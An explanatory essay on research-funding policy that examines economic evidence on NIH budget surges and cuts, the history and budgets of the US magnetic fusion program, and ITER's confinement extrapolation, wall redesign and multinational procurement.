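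In *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, Faust (2026) writes that the administration has again asked for deep cuts to the health agencies in 2027, and expects Congress to refuse again. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and the temporary funding law expires on December 11, 2026.

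## Estimating what an extra research dollar produces

Congress justified doubling the NIH budget as a way to improve health, so the disruption to laboratories and careers might have been worthwhile if the money had produced many more treatments. To judge that, economists have to estimate what researchers would have discovered without the extra money. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of research on the agency's funding, government committees had asked since the 1950s whether the NIH was good value, and most concluded that it was, based on impressions and simple trends.

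### Why funding and results rise together

Promising fields attract money, which makes it hard to tell whether the money made them productive. The leukemia drug Gleevec grew out of decades of government-funded research on gene mutations and cell signaling. Its success may have encouraged both the NIH and drug companies to spend more on cell signaling. Patents in that field would then have risen along with NIH funding even if the new NIH money had achieved nothing.

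Studies of individual laboratories face the same difficulty. The NIH may recognize from applications which laboratories are about to become more productive, according to *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, and funded laboratories may also hire better people. Either would make grants look more effective than they are.

A simple comparison can also miss benefits, because research may help only decades later or with a different disease. A discovery made with an NIH grant is also no net gain if a company would have funded the same work anyway. In a study that Sampat reviews, the economist Margaret Blume-Kohout compared NIH funding for 67 groups of diseases with the number of drugs entering human trials. More funding was associated with more early trials but no reliable increase in late ones. She acknowledged that something else could have driven both NIH and company research.

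### Luck at the funding line

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided these problems in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2018) by looking for fields that had received extra money by luck. At the NIH, a panel of scientists scores applications in its subject, whatever disease they concern. Each disease institute then ranks its applications by how they placed within their panels and funds them in that order until the money runs out. A good application can miss the cutoff because its panel happened to receive many strong ones that year.

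Suppose every grant costs $2 million and the cancer institute can fund five of ten applications with nearly equal scores, five on cell signaling and five on tumor physiology. On average, each field should win two and a half grants, worth $5 million. If cell signaling wins two and tumor physiology wins three, cell signaling gets $1 million less than expected and tumor physiology gets a $1 million windfall. Using data from 1980 to 2012, Azoulay and his colleagues calculated these shortfalls and windfalls for each combination of disease, scientific field and year, and compared them with later patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

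They counted every company patent that cited research similar to the NIH's, whether or not it cited an NIH-funded paper. If NIH grants had merely replaced company spending, this total would not have grown. It did grow, by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million, or about one patent for every two or three grants. (Sampat, one of the co-authors, gives the figure as 2.3 in his review.)

About half of the extra patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's responsibility, so an institute that counted only patents for its own disease would underestimate its effect by about half. These spillovers support the scientists who argued in 1971 that discoveries useful against cancer could come from anywhere in biology.

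The method works only if luck decides who wins near the cutoff. Sampat reports some support for this. Better scores predict more publications, citations and patents across all funded grants, but a reanalysis found that they predict much less near the cutoff. A bigger weakness is that the method measures output in patents, which vary enormously in value and may never lead to a treatment.

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used the same cutoff to study individual scientists. Applicants who barely won a grant should be about as able as those who barely missed, so any later difference in their output should come from the grant. Winning produced only about one more publication over the next five years, probably in part because many of the losers found money elsewhere. If so, the result is a poor guide to the effects of a general cut, which would take away that other money too. In a separate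 study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, they found that winners published more and were more likely to remain active researchers.

### Higher wages or more research

A national surge in research funding can change what scientists earn, although a $1 million windfall does not. Training a scientist takes years, so when the government suddenly wants more research, laboratories have to compete for existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used national survey data on pay and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly. The effect was strongest in defense-related occupations, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

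He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. At the upper end, a budget that officials expect to pay for 150 projects would pay for only 100. Companies without government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

This probably affected biology less during the NIH doubling, because laboratories could hire postdocs from abroad. The effect should be larger in a field with few trained people and few places to recruit more.

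### The price of changing the subject

A surge with a single goal also has to attract scientists who are working on something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimated how much money that takes. The NIH sometimes sets aside funds for a topic it has chosen and issues a call for applications. Myers used an algorithm to score how closely each call matched each scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare technical topics that appeared in both, and then looked at who applied. His sample contained 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, of which only about one in 1,800 led to an application.

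Scientists responded to money, but far more to familiarity. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times larger than that of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). According to an earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

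One standard deviation, the typical spread in how far scientists' new proposals depart from their earlier work, is a small distance. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Possible next projects are a dengue vaccine for monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in that kind of virus, with about one standard deviation between successive projects.

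Suppose a government wants to move 500 laboratories toward its goal. If an extra $1 million is a fourfold increase, each laboratory starts with about $333,000 a year. Assume also that each further step takes the same proportional increase. The funding a laboratory needs is then

F = F₀ × 4ᵈ

where F₀ is its present funding and d is the distance in standard deviations. The elasticity follows from the same formula: 1 percent more money moves a laboratory by about 0.007 standard deviations, and twice as much money moves it by half of one.

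| Distance moved (standard deviations) | Yearly funding per laboratory | Extra yearly cost for 500 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.67 million | $167 million |
| 1 | $1.33 million | $500 million |
| 2 | $5.33 million | $2.5 billion |

Myers studied marginal changes of topic, so the last row is an extrapolation. The middle row is roughly comparable to the Special Virus Cancer Program. The program's average contract was about four and a half times the size of the cancer institute's other virology grants, though this was partly because some contracts paid for bulk supplies.

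The estimate may overstate the cost of distance itself. NIH staff told Myers that they often issued these calls to fund topics where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those topics for other reasons, in which case part of the premium compensated them for working on a problem they found unattractive.

Laboratories can spend the premium on research, so it is not simply lost. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But Sampat points out that this advantage disappears after adjusting for the scientist and the field. The grants seem to have attracted good scientists without making them more productive, so an estimate of what the grants produced should subtract the work those scientists gave up.

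A funder can pay less by recruiting people who are easy to attract: scientists who already work close to the goal, students who have not yet built a career on another subject, and scientists who need a new problem, as polio virologists did in the 1960s. In a large funding surge, the funder soon runs out of such people and has to pay more to recruit scientists from more distant fields.

### Large cuts and sudden gaps

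In 2025, after the administration proposed cutting the NIH by 40 percent, Azoulay, Danielle Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy asked which drugs had drawn on research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes how they marked the 40 percent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 with the worst review scores as "at risk". They then searched for links between those grants and the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 (Good Science Project, *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?*, 2025).

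Fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged money from an at-risk grant. For 51 percent of the drugs studied, a patent cited at least one publication that such a grant had supported. The affected drugs include Gleevec and the HIV medicines Emtriva and Truvada, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines*.

A citation does not show that a drug depended on the research, and the 51 percent is less striking given that a single link to an at-risk grant is enough for a drug to count. Among the 59 percent of drugs whose patents cited any NIH-funded research, nearly nine in ten had such a link. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded publications, and each has an independent 40 percent chance of being at risk, the chance that at least one is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. By a stricter measure, only about 12 percent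 of the drugs had at least a quarter of their cited publications come from at-risk grants. Still, the study is good evidence that the NIH's lower-scored grants were not simply waste.

Sudden gaps in funding do damage even when the money eventually arrives. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payment records to tax and earnings data to follow people whose laboratories depended on a single R01. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, their chance of not working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. About half of those who dropped out appear to have left permanently.

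The 2025 cuts were more severe than a delay. By May, the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion (ITIF, *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, 2025). Where those terminations were not reversed, laboratories probably lost more staff than Tham and colleagues' figures suggest.

### Did the doubling produce better medicine?

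Between 1999 and 2003 the NIH received about $37 billion more than it would have if its budget had stayed at the 1998 level. If every extra $10 million produced 2.7 patents, that money would have produced about 10,000 extra patents, or around 7,000 after Goolsbee's correction for wages.

But the 2.7 comes from small differences in funding between fields within a working system. The NIH already had laboratories, trained staff and reviewers who could recognize good research, and companies knew how to turn the results into products. Small windfalls cannot show what happens when every field expands at once and many of the new laboratories then lose their grants. They are even less informative about a sudden doubling of funding in a field without a theory, where reviewers may not know which proposals are promising and perhaps nobody can use the results.

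Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the NIH doubling "mixed, at best". The agency was under pressure to spend each year's money quickly, and he thinks the surge did little to fix cautious peer review or bias against new investigators and may have worsened both. He suspects that none of this was good for innovative research or new therapies. This is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect, since he acknowledges that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the doubling.

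He still favors a larger NIH budget if it grows gradually and some of the money pays for experiments on how to choose research, possibly including randomized trials of peer review. He says very little has been learned since the Second World War about how to spend the budget well, even though it has grown a thousandfold after inflation.

Economists can also study surges that politicians launched for reasons unconnected with the economy, such as the expansion of space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens did this for federal research spending as a whole, as Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. They found that increases in nondefense research funding raised productivity in the long run. These surges are closer to crash funding than a windfall at the NIH is, but an average over many programs cannot show whether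 immature sciences did as well as mature ones.

Much of what the NIH is supposed to achieve remains unmeasured. The studies of drugs mostly cover small molecules, because the Food and Drug Administration publishes a list that connects those drugs to their patents. They leave out most biologics, medicines made from living cells, which account for a growing share of new approvals. They also leave out unpatented advances in prevention and care. Even for the drugs they cover, economists have rarely measured how much patients' health improved.

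Economists have also paid little attention to the large targeted programs, including the War on Cancer. The main exception Sampat identifies is the Committee on Medical Research, which directed American medical research during the Second World War. It set priorities with the military, coordinated laboratories and paid for everything from basic studies to manufacturing. Its successes included the mass production of penicillin. But doctors already knew that penicillin could cure infections, and the main task was to make enough of it, which was closer to building a rocket for Apollo than to curing cancer in 1971.

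## Setting a timetable for fusion: the American magnetic program

The science behind fusion power was better understood than the science behind curing cancer, but less well understood than that behind mass-producing penicillin. By the 1970s physicists could write down the conditions a fusion reactor had to meet, much as the 1941 uranium committee had written down a critical radius. But their formula included how long a very hot gas would hold its heat, and nobody could reliably calculate this for a machine that had not been built. The American government still published a timetable for fusion in 1976.

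### What a fusion reactor has to do

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they form helium and a free neutron and release energy. Both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. Reaching those speeds requires heating the fuel to about 100 million degrees or more, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. A plasma cools when it touches the machine's wall, so magnetic fusion machines use magnetic fields to keep it away from the wall.

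The plasma also has to be dense, so that nuclei collide often, and well insulated. Physicists measure the insulation by the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. A plasma that holds 10 megajoules of heat and loses it at 10 megawatts has a confinement time of one second.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these quantities combine. A cubic meter of plasma with n nuclei at temperature T holds heat of 3nT, so it loses 3nT/τ every second, where τ is the confinement time. Its fusion reactions release n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where E is the energy of one reaction and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. Only a fifth of this energy stays in the plasma, because the neutrons carry the rest into the walls. Outside heaters have to make up the difference. If Q is the fusion power divided by the heating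 power, the plasma stays hot when

nTτ = 12T² / [(0.2 + 1/Q)⟨σv⟩E]

The left side is the triple product, the usual measure of progress. Physicists give temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 12 million degrees. By this formula, a plasma at 15 keV needs a triple product of about 0.5 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ to reach Q = 1, or scientific breakeven. Ignition, when the plasma needs no outside heating, takes about 3 × 10²¹. Real plasmas are uneven, contain impurities and lose energy as X-rays, so a tokamak, the leading type of magnetic machine, needs about 10²¹ for breakeven.

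A reactor can trade density against confinement time, but neither can make up for a low temperature. For example, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories passed 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which was too cold for breakeven (Wurzel and Hsu, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, 2025).

Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. For magnetic machines, the input usually means only the heat delivered to the plasma, and for laser fusion it means the light that reaches the target. Neither includes all the electricity the facility draws. Suppose the heaters turn half their electricity into heat in the plasma, and a power station turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity. One unit of heating then takes two units of electricity, which take five units of heat to generate. The heating itself returns one of the five and fusion must supply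 the other four, so the reactor needs a Q of 4 just to run its own heaters. A working power station needs a Q of more than 10, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000).

### The money after 1973

American fusion budgets hardly grew in the 1960s. Late in the decade, Soviet physicists announced much better confinement in the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber with a strong current running through the plasma. Other countries rushed to build their own. In June 1973, four months before the oil embargo, Nixon announced that he would nearly double planned spending on energy research over five years, according to *Starpower*, a 1987 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

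The embargo led Congress to increase funding further. According to Rowberg, the magnetic fusion budget rose from $144 million in 1973 to $815 million in 1977, in 2000 dollars. It grew nearly sixfold in four years, while the National Cancer Institute's budget had taken six years to somewhat more than double. Congress also authorized $215 million for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, expecting it to give the first major demonstration of breakeven.

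### The plan of 1976

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the program, set out five possible schedules, which it called "Logics". Each ended in a demonstration plant, a reactor that would show electric companies what a commercial one could do. The table is based on ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976).

| Schedule | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
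|---|---|---|
| I. Level research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners expected a faster program to be slightly cheaper, up to a point, because the government would pay to run the laboratories for fewer years. Beyond that point, they expected going faster to cost much more. Schedule V would have finished three years sooner than Schedule IV and cost $5.4 billion more.

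The planners knew that results might be disappointing. They scheduled formal assessments in 1979 for tokamaks, 1982 for magnetic mirrors and 1985 for other designs, and graded possible findings as good, fair or poor. Even with the full budget of Schedule III, a pessimistic set of tokamak results would have delayed the plant from 1998 to 2005. These assessments resembled the decision points in the virus program's plan, but used criteria that physicists could measure. Still, the reference version of Schedule III called for a decision in 1979 to build the next large tokamak, two years before TFTR was due to start.

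### The 1980 act and the budgets that followed

In 1980 Representative Mike McCormack persuaded Congress to make the timetable a national goal. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the program, called his first bill unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The final act set goals of an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant by about 2000. It also recommended doubling the budget, after inflation, within seven years. President Carter signed it on October 7, but the act provided no money for the increase, and Congress never appropriated it.

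The next table sets two of the 1976 schedules beside the money that Congress provided. Rowberg's price index converts the appropriations into 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Schedule II (millions) | Schedule III (millions) | Appropriated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 | $410 | $325 |
| 1982 | $403 | $755 | $322 |
| 1985 | $415 | $686 | $273 |
| 1990 | $613 | $746 | $173 |
| 1995 | $600 | $1,041 | $168 |
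| 1998 | $683 | $654 | $99 |
| Total, 1978–98 | $10,900 | $15,500 | $4,500 |

The program kept up with Schedule II for two years, but by 1998 it had received less than half the funding that schedule required and 29 percent of what Schedule III required.

Ronald Reagan's administration at first spared fusion from cuts, regarding it as long-term research that companies would not pay for. Between 1981 and 1984 the fusion budget rose from $394 million to $468 million in nominal dollars, while the budget for solar and other renewable energy fell from $711 million to $212 million, according to OTA. Deep cuts to fusion began in 1986. In 1996 Congress cut another third from the fusion budget and told the Department of Energy to concentrate on science, and TFTR closed the following year.

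Oil had become cheap again after the shortages of the 1970s, and Congress's auditors had warned in 1979 that fusion would not solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems. The physicist Robert Conn argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* (1999) that outside events caused every major rise and fall in fusion funding, and that scientific results never produced a large, lasting increase by themselves.

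The target dates got later as funding fell. By 1984 the department was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off. In 1990 an advisory committee proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, with a budget that would have nearly doubled in six years, but Congress did not provide that money either. After the 1996 cut, the department stopped setting a date.

### The machine that never ran

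The most expensive project to be abandoned was a magnetic mirror at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. A mirror machine holds plasma in a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at each end, which reflect most particles back toward the middle, though some always leak out. In 1976, designers of mirror reactors expected a gain of only 1.0 to 1.1.

Livermore won approval that year for a large mirror machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. Its scientists then had an idea for reducing the leaks, and it seemed good enough to make mirrors competitive with tokamaks. In 1979 they proposed to more than triple the size of the machine, now called MFTF-B, before testing the idea. They would check the theory in a smaller experiment during construction, so that builders could make changes if necessary. The virus program had taken a similar risk when it planned to mass-produce viruses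 before proving that they caused human cancer.

Edwin Kintner, who directed the fusion program, had a second reason for backing the machine. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* quotes him as wanting "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". Workers finished MFTF-B in February 1986 at a cost of $372 million. On the day of the dedication, the Secretary of Energy congratulated the staff by letter and told them the budget deficit required him to put the machine on standby. Nobody ever ran it, and the laboratory scrapped what remained in 1998.

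After inflation, the fusion budget was 31 percent smaller in 1986 than in 1977. The surge had been large enough to start a second major machine, but a large machine also commits the agency to years of operating costs. The NIH's four-year grants also committed it to future spending, on a smaller scale.

### What the money bought

The program still made great progress. By 1987, according to OTA, TFTR had raised the product of density and confinement time to 10,000 times the level of the 1950s, and ion temperatures had risen 200-fold. Nuclear News (2002) reported that laboratory fusion power increased 100-million-fold in 20 years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s.

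TFTR set the tokamak record for the triple product in the mid-1990s, with ions hotter than 40 keV. But the triple product is a good guide to energy gain only between about 10 and 30 keV, so the extra heat raised the triple product more than the gain. At its best, TFTR produced about a quarter as much fusion power as the heating power it received. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a larger tokamak in England, reached a gain of between 0.6 and 0.7, which was still the tokamak record in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 survey. Laser fusion passed breakeven in 2022, counting only the laser light that reached the target as input.

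JET's last campaigns aimed at longer pulses rather than higher gain. JET released 59 megajoules in a single shot in 2021, with a gain of 0.33, and 69 megajoules in 2023, with a gain of 0.37. Sixty-nine megajoules is about the energy in two liters of gasoline. JET closed at the end of 2023.

The money also benefited other fields. In the decade before 1987, the program paid to educate most of the plasma physicists trained in the United States, many of whom later went into defense and space research. The computer center that opened at Livermore in 1974 for fusion researchers became the country's first unclassified national supercomputing center, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Neil Armstrong visits LLNL to discuss magnetic fusion*.

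### Is fusion late only because the government starved it?

Fusion researchers often blame the budget for the lack of a fusion power station, and they have a strong case. The program received less than a third of the money planned for the 1998 date and did not build the machines that were supposed to follow TFTR. Dean (2004), who makes this comparison in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, led the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is partly defending his own work. He thinks one canceled machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, would probably have achieved ignition by 2004.

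TFTR is the best evidence against the word "only", because Congress did pay for that machine and it fell well short of breakeven. As late as 1987, OTA judged that breakeven "seems highly probable" once the operators added tritium. Tight budgets may help explain why the operators waited until 1993 to run the main tritium experiments, but not why the gain was so low.

The planners of 1976 were extrapolating a long way, as their own figures show.

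| | In 1976 | Expected in a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Ion temperature | 0.5–1.5 keV | About 10 keV |
| Heating by particle beams | 0.3 megawatts | About 100 megawatts |
| Plasma radius | 0.5 meters | 2–4 meters |
| Plasma current | 1 million amperes | 10 million amperes |

The first row gives typical results of the time, and the last two describe a Princeton tokamak that had just begun operating. Heat escapes from a tokamak much faster than particle collisions can explain, mainly because turbulence carries it outward. Physicists had no reliable theory of this turbulence, so they measured confinement in existing machines and extended the trend to larger ones. ERDA's planners wrote that heat losses might change significantly at temperatures above 1 to 2 keV, the limit of their experience.

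The trend did change in the early 1980s, when experimenters found that confinement worsened as they increased the beam power. In 1982 the German tokamak ASDEX unexpectedly entered a state in which confinement roughly doubled, and later designs depended on that state. Under Schedule III, the government would have chosen its next tokamak three years before that discovery. With more money, researchers might have learned all this sooner, but they might also have learned it from an expensive machine of the wrong size.

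Fusion researchers had other problems to solve besides confinement. Instabilities can throw the plasma against the wall within thousandths of a second, and they limit how much pressure a magnetic field can hold. Atoms knocked off the wall cool the plasma. The fast neutrons from fusion damage the reactor's structure, and engineers needed an intense source of them to find out which materials would last. Schedule III included a $500 million test reactor for this kind of work, but the United States never built it. In 1986 the department's advisory board still listed the behavior of an ignited plasma among the central scientific questions.

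The plan's cost estimates also look far too low. It budgeted $400 million for a tokamak that would approach or reach ignition and $800 million for an experimental power reactor. ITER, the international tokamak meant to do much of the work of both, has cost several times their combined budget, even after adjusting for inflation. If Congress had funded Schedule III in full, the money would probably have run out well before the program reached the demonstration plant.

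Spending abroad provides another rough check. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years. If its share of the money was similar, the world spent at least $13 billion between 1978 and 1998, not far short of the cost of Schedule III. No country came close to a demonstration plant. But Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak at about the same time, so a single program with the same money might have made more progress.

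Underfunding therefore explains much of the delay, because researchers couldn't test the next step without building the next machine. More money would have brought results sooner, but some of those results would have pushed back the dates set in 1976.

### The tokamak and its rivals

In the early 1960s Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among its five fusion designs. The commission refused because it thought it was too early. The Soviet results then settled the choice in practice. By the mid-1970s most leaders of the field believed the budget could support only one more experiment on the scale of TFTR. Livermore's mirror won that place over the theta pinch at Los Alamos, which squeezed plasma with a rapidly rising magnetic field.

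ERDA had intended to develop other designs alongside the tokamak. Schedule III set aside $2.6 billion to build tokamaks and $2 billion to build machines for other designs. In 1978 a review panel wanted to delay the successor to TFTR until the alternatives had caught up. But according to Dean, when budgets fell in the 1980s, managers protected the tokamak by cutting the others. Many scientists considered tokamaks too complicated and too expensive for a power station, and in the early 1990s they staged what he calls "a revolt, of sorts". It slowed the tokamak program and won back some money for other designs.

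Concentrating on the tokamak made sense if the first goal was breakeven, because no other magnetic design had come as close. Rowberg points out that the first design to prove the science may not make the best power station. No one can tell from the record whether the managers dropped a better design. One of the revived designs, the field-reversed configuration, reached an electron temperature of about 1 keV only in results published since 2022, while typical experiments in 1976 were already at 1 to 2 keV. The gap could mean that the design is worse, or that it had far less money for most of those years.

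## Building a machine before the physics is complete: ITER

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is supposed to take magnetic fusion well past breakeven. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating delivered to the plasma, an energy gain of 10. It will not generate electricity, and running the plant may take another 300 megawatts of electrical power, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). A power station that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would get only 200 megawatts from ITER's 500.

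The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an idea that dates from 1985. In 1998 the partners at the time had a design for a larger machine meant to ignite, but they found it too expensive and asked for one at about half the price. Engineers finished the smaller design in 2001, but they still had no theory for calculating how long its plasma would hold heat.

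### Sizing the machine by extrapolation

The designers turned to statistics. Physicists collected measurements from many tokamaks and looked for the formula that best matched the confinement times. They assumed that confinement time was a product of powers of quantities such as the current and the size. Its logarithm is then a weighted sum of the logarithms of those quantities, and ordinary regression can estimate the weights.

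In 1990 they did not have enough data on the state they most needed. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement*, published that year as a basis for ITER's design, gave formulas for ordinary plasmas only. ITER was going to rely on H-mode, the better-insulated state that the ASDEX team had found in 1982. In the available data, H-mode confinement was roughly 2.1 times what the ordinary formula gave for JET and 2.3 times for ASDEX. By the late 1990s there was a database for H-mode too, and an expert group recommended the formula that physicists still use as their standard, known as IPB98(y,2):

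τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × P^−0.69 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78

Here τ is the energy confinement time in seconds, I is the plasma current in millions of amperes, B is the magnetic field in teslas, and P is the power in megawatts that the plasma loses and the heating has to replace. The density n is in units of 10¹⁹ particles per cubic meter, and M is the average mass of the fuel nuclei, 2.5 for an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium. R is the distance in meters from the center of the doughnut's hole to the middle of the plasma, ε is the plasma's own radius divided by R, and κ is the plasma's height divided by its width.

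For ITER's target, P follows from the power balance. A fifth of the 500 megawatts of fusion power, or 100 megawatts, stays in the plasma, and the heaters add 50 megawatts. If about a third of this total leaves the core as radiation, roughly 100 megawatts remain to escape by the processes the formula describes. The table compares ITER with a strong JET plasma, using rounded values and assuming the same shape and fuel.

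| | JET | ITER | Effect on confinement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (million amperes) | 3.5 | 15 | × 3.87 |
| Magnetic field (teslas) | 3.4 | 5.3 | × 1.07 |
| Density (10¹⁹ per cubic meter) | 8 | 10 | × 1.10 |
| Power lost (megawatts) | 25 | 100 | × 0.38 |
| R (meters) | 2.9 | 6.2 | × 4.47 |

Together these factors raise the confinement time nearly eightfold, from 0.42 seconds to 3.3, with almost all of the gain coming from size and current. At 3.3 seconds and 100 megawatts, the plasma holds 330 megajoules of heat. In a volume of about 830 cubic meters, that gives an average temperature of about 8 keV. A uniform plasma at that temperature would release roughly 400 megawatts. In a real plasma, the hotter center increases the output, while helium and impurities reduce it by diluting the fuel. So 500 megawatts is a reasonable target if the formula holds.

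*Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives a confinement time of 3.7 seconds for a case with 40 megawatts of heating, with a standard deviation of 14 percent and a 95 percent range of 28 percent either way. A small error in confinement becomes a large error in energy gain because the exponent on P is negative. Extra heating shortens the confinement time, so the heat in the plasma grows only as P^0.31. If confinement is 14 percent worse than the formula predicts, keeping the plasma equally hot takes 1/0.86^(1/0.31), or 1.63 times as much power. The heaters then have to supply about 113 megawatts instead of 50, and the gain falls from 10 to 4.4. A 28 percent shortfall lowers the gain to about 2, while confinement 14 percent better than predicted would raise it above 30.

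The statistical range also assumes that the formula has the right form. *On the extrapolation to ITER of discharges in present tokamaks* compares the standard formula with rivals in which the exponent on power is about −1/2 instead of −2/3. The standard formula also implies that confinement gets much worse as the plasma's pressure rises, whereas the rivals imply little effect. Physicists are still trying to improve the standard formula. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), for example, adds machine-learned corrections to it. No tokamak has yet run at ITER's size, so nobody can check any of these formulas at that size.

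### What else the designers did not know

Disruptions were a bigger threat to the machine than poor confinement. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and then its current. The collapsing current pushes hard on the surrounding metal and can accelerate a beam of "runaway" electrons, which may burn into the wall. ITER is designed to carry several times JET's current, so a disruption that JET would survive could damage ITER badly. Its engineers now plan to stop disruptions with 27 injectors that shoot shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) that tests on existing tokamaks have helped the design but also revealed possible limits, such as fragments that do not penetrate far enough.

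In H-mode, heat builds up behind the insulating layer at the plasma's edge and escapes in bursts, which at ITER's scale could wear away the surfaces they strike. To control these bursts, the designers added 27 magnetic coils inside the vessel, a late change to a crowded part of the machine.

The fuel was another open problem. Tritium is very rare in nature, so a power station would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. ITER will only test small sections of blanket, so it could meet its energy goal without solving this problem. Barabaschi writes that after decades of research, no design breeds enough tritium while fitting within ITER's dimensions and surviving the full range of its operating conditions.

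### Changing the wall

The designers originally chose beryllium for the wall facing the plasma because it is a light metal and a plasma tolerates a fair amount of it. Europe refitted JET with a beryllium wall and a tungsten divertor, the part that takes the plasma's exhaust heat, so physicists could practice for ITER.

In its 2024 plan, ITER switched the wall material from beryllium to tungsten. Barabaschi explains that physicists had learned how melted beryllium could form bridges between parts of the wall during a disruption, letting currents flow and create forces large enough to break something in a single event. Beryllium is also toxic, wears away faster and traps tritium. Tungsten melts at a much higher temperature, but a plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much of it, because each heavy tungsten atom radiates so much energy that a little contamination can cool the core.

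One change then led to others. To keep tungsten out of the core, ITER needed more heating, with 72 microwave generators by the tritium phase instead of 24. It also needed a system for coating the wall with boron. ITER will start with a temporary wall that has no water cooling, because runaway electrons could pierce a water-cooled wall and flood the vessel. The final, water-cooled wall will be installed before the tritium experiments, by which time the operators should know how to avoid most disruptions. Manufacturers had already finished more than half of the steel blocks that the wall panels sit on, so engineers have to correct the alignment by making the new panels thicker or thinner.

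Barabaschi reports that modeling and experiments have found no obstacle serious enough to rule out a gain of 10 with a tungsten wall. Researchers learned about the danger from beryllium before ITER ran, but after the members had spent years on prototypes of beryllium panels.

### Seven members, each making parts

The members contribute to ITER mostly by supplying components. Each has an agency that buys them from the member's own industry and delivers them to the central organization in France. Europe covers 45.46 percent of the construction cost, and the other six members share the rest about equally.

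*Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, describes how this works. The members have agreed on a value in credits for each package of parts. An agency earns the credits when the central organization confirms that it has reached a milestone, however much the work has cost, so the member that makes the parts pays for any overrun. This protects the other members and gives each one a reason to control its own costs. It also makes changes difficult, because a single agency may have to pay for a change that benefits the whole machine. Since 2015 the central organization has used a reserve fund to pay for the changes it requests. Fusion for Energy still calls these changes a major problem of previous years and says that nobody can eliminate them.

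The members also wanted experience with the most important technologies, so they divided up even single systems. Six of them helped make the magnets, which took about 17 years. Nine suppliers made the strands for the most demanding superconductor, and 13 more, with over 30 subcontractors, turned the superconductor into finished cable. For the divertor, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the supporting bodies, and Russia the central domes. A Chinese group assembles these parts and ships them to France. Every handover needs matching drawings, tolerances and inspections, and a late part from one country can hold up finished parts from three others.

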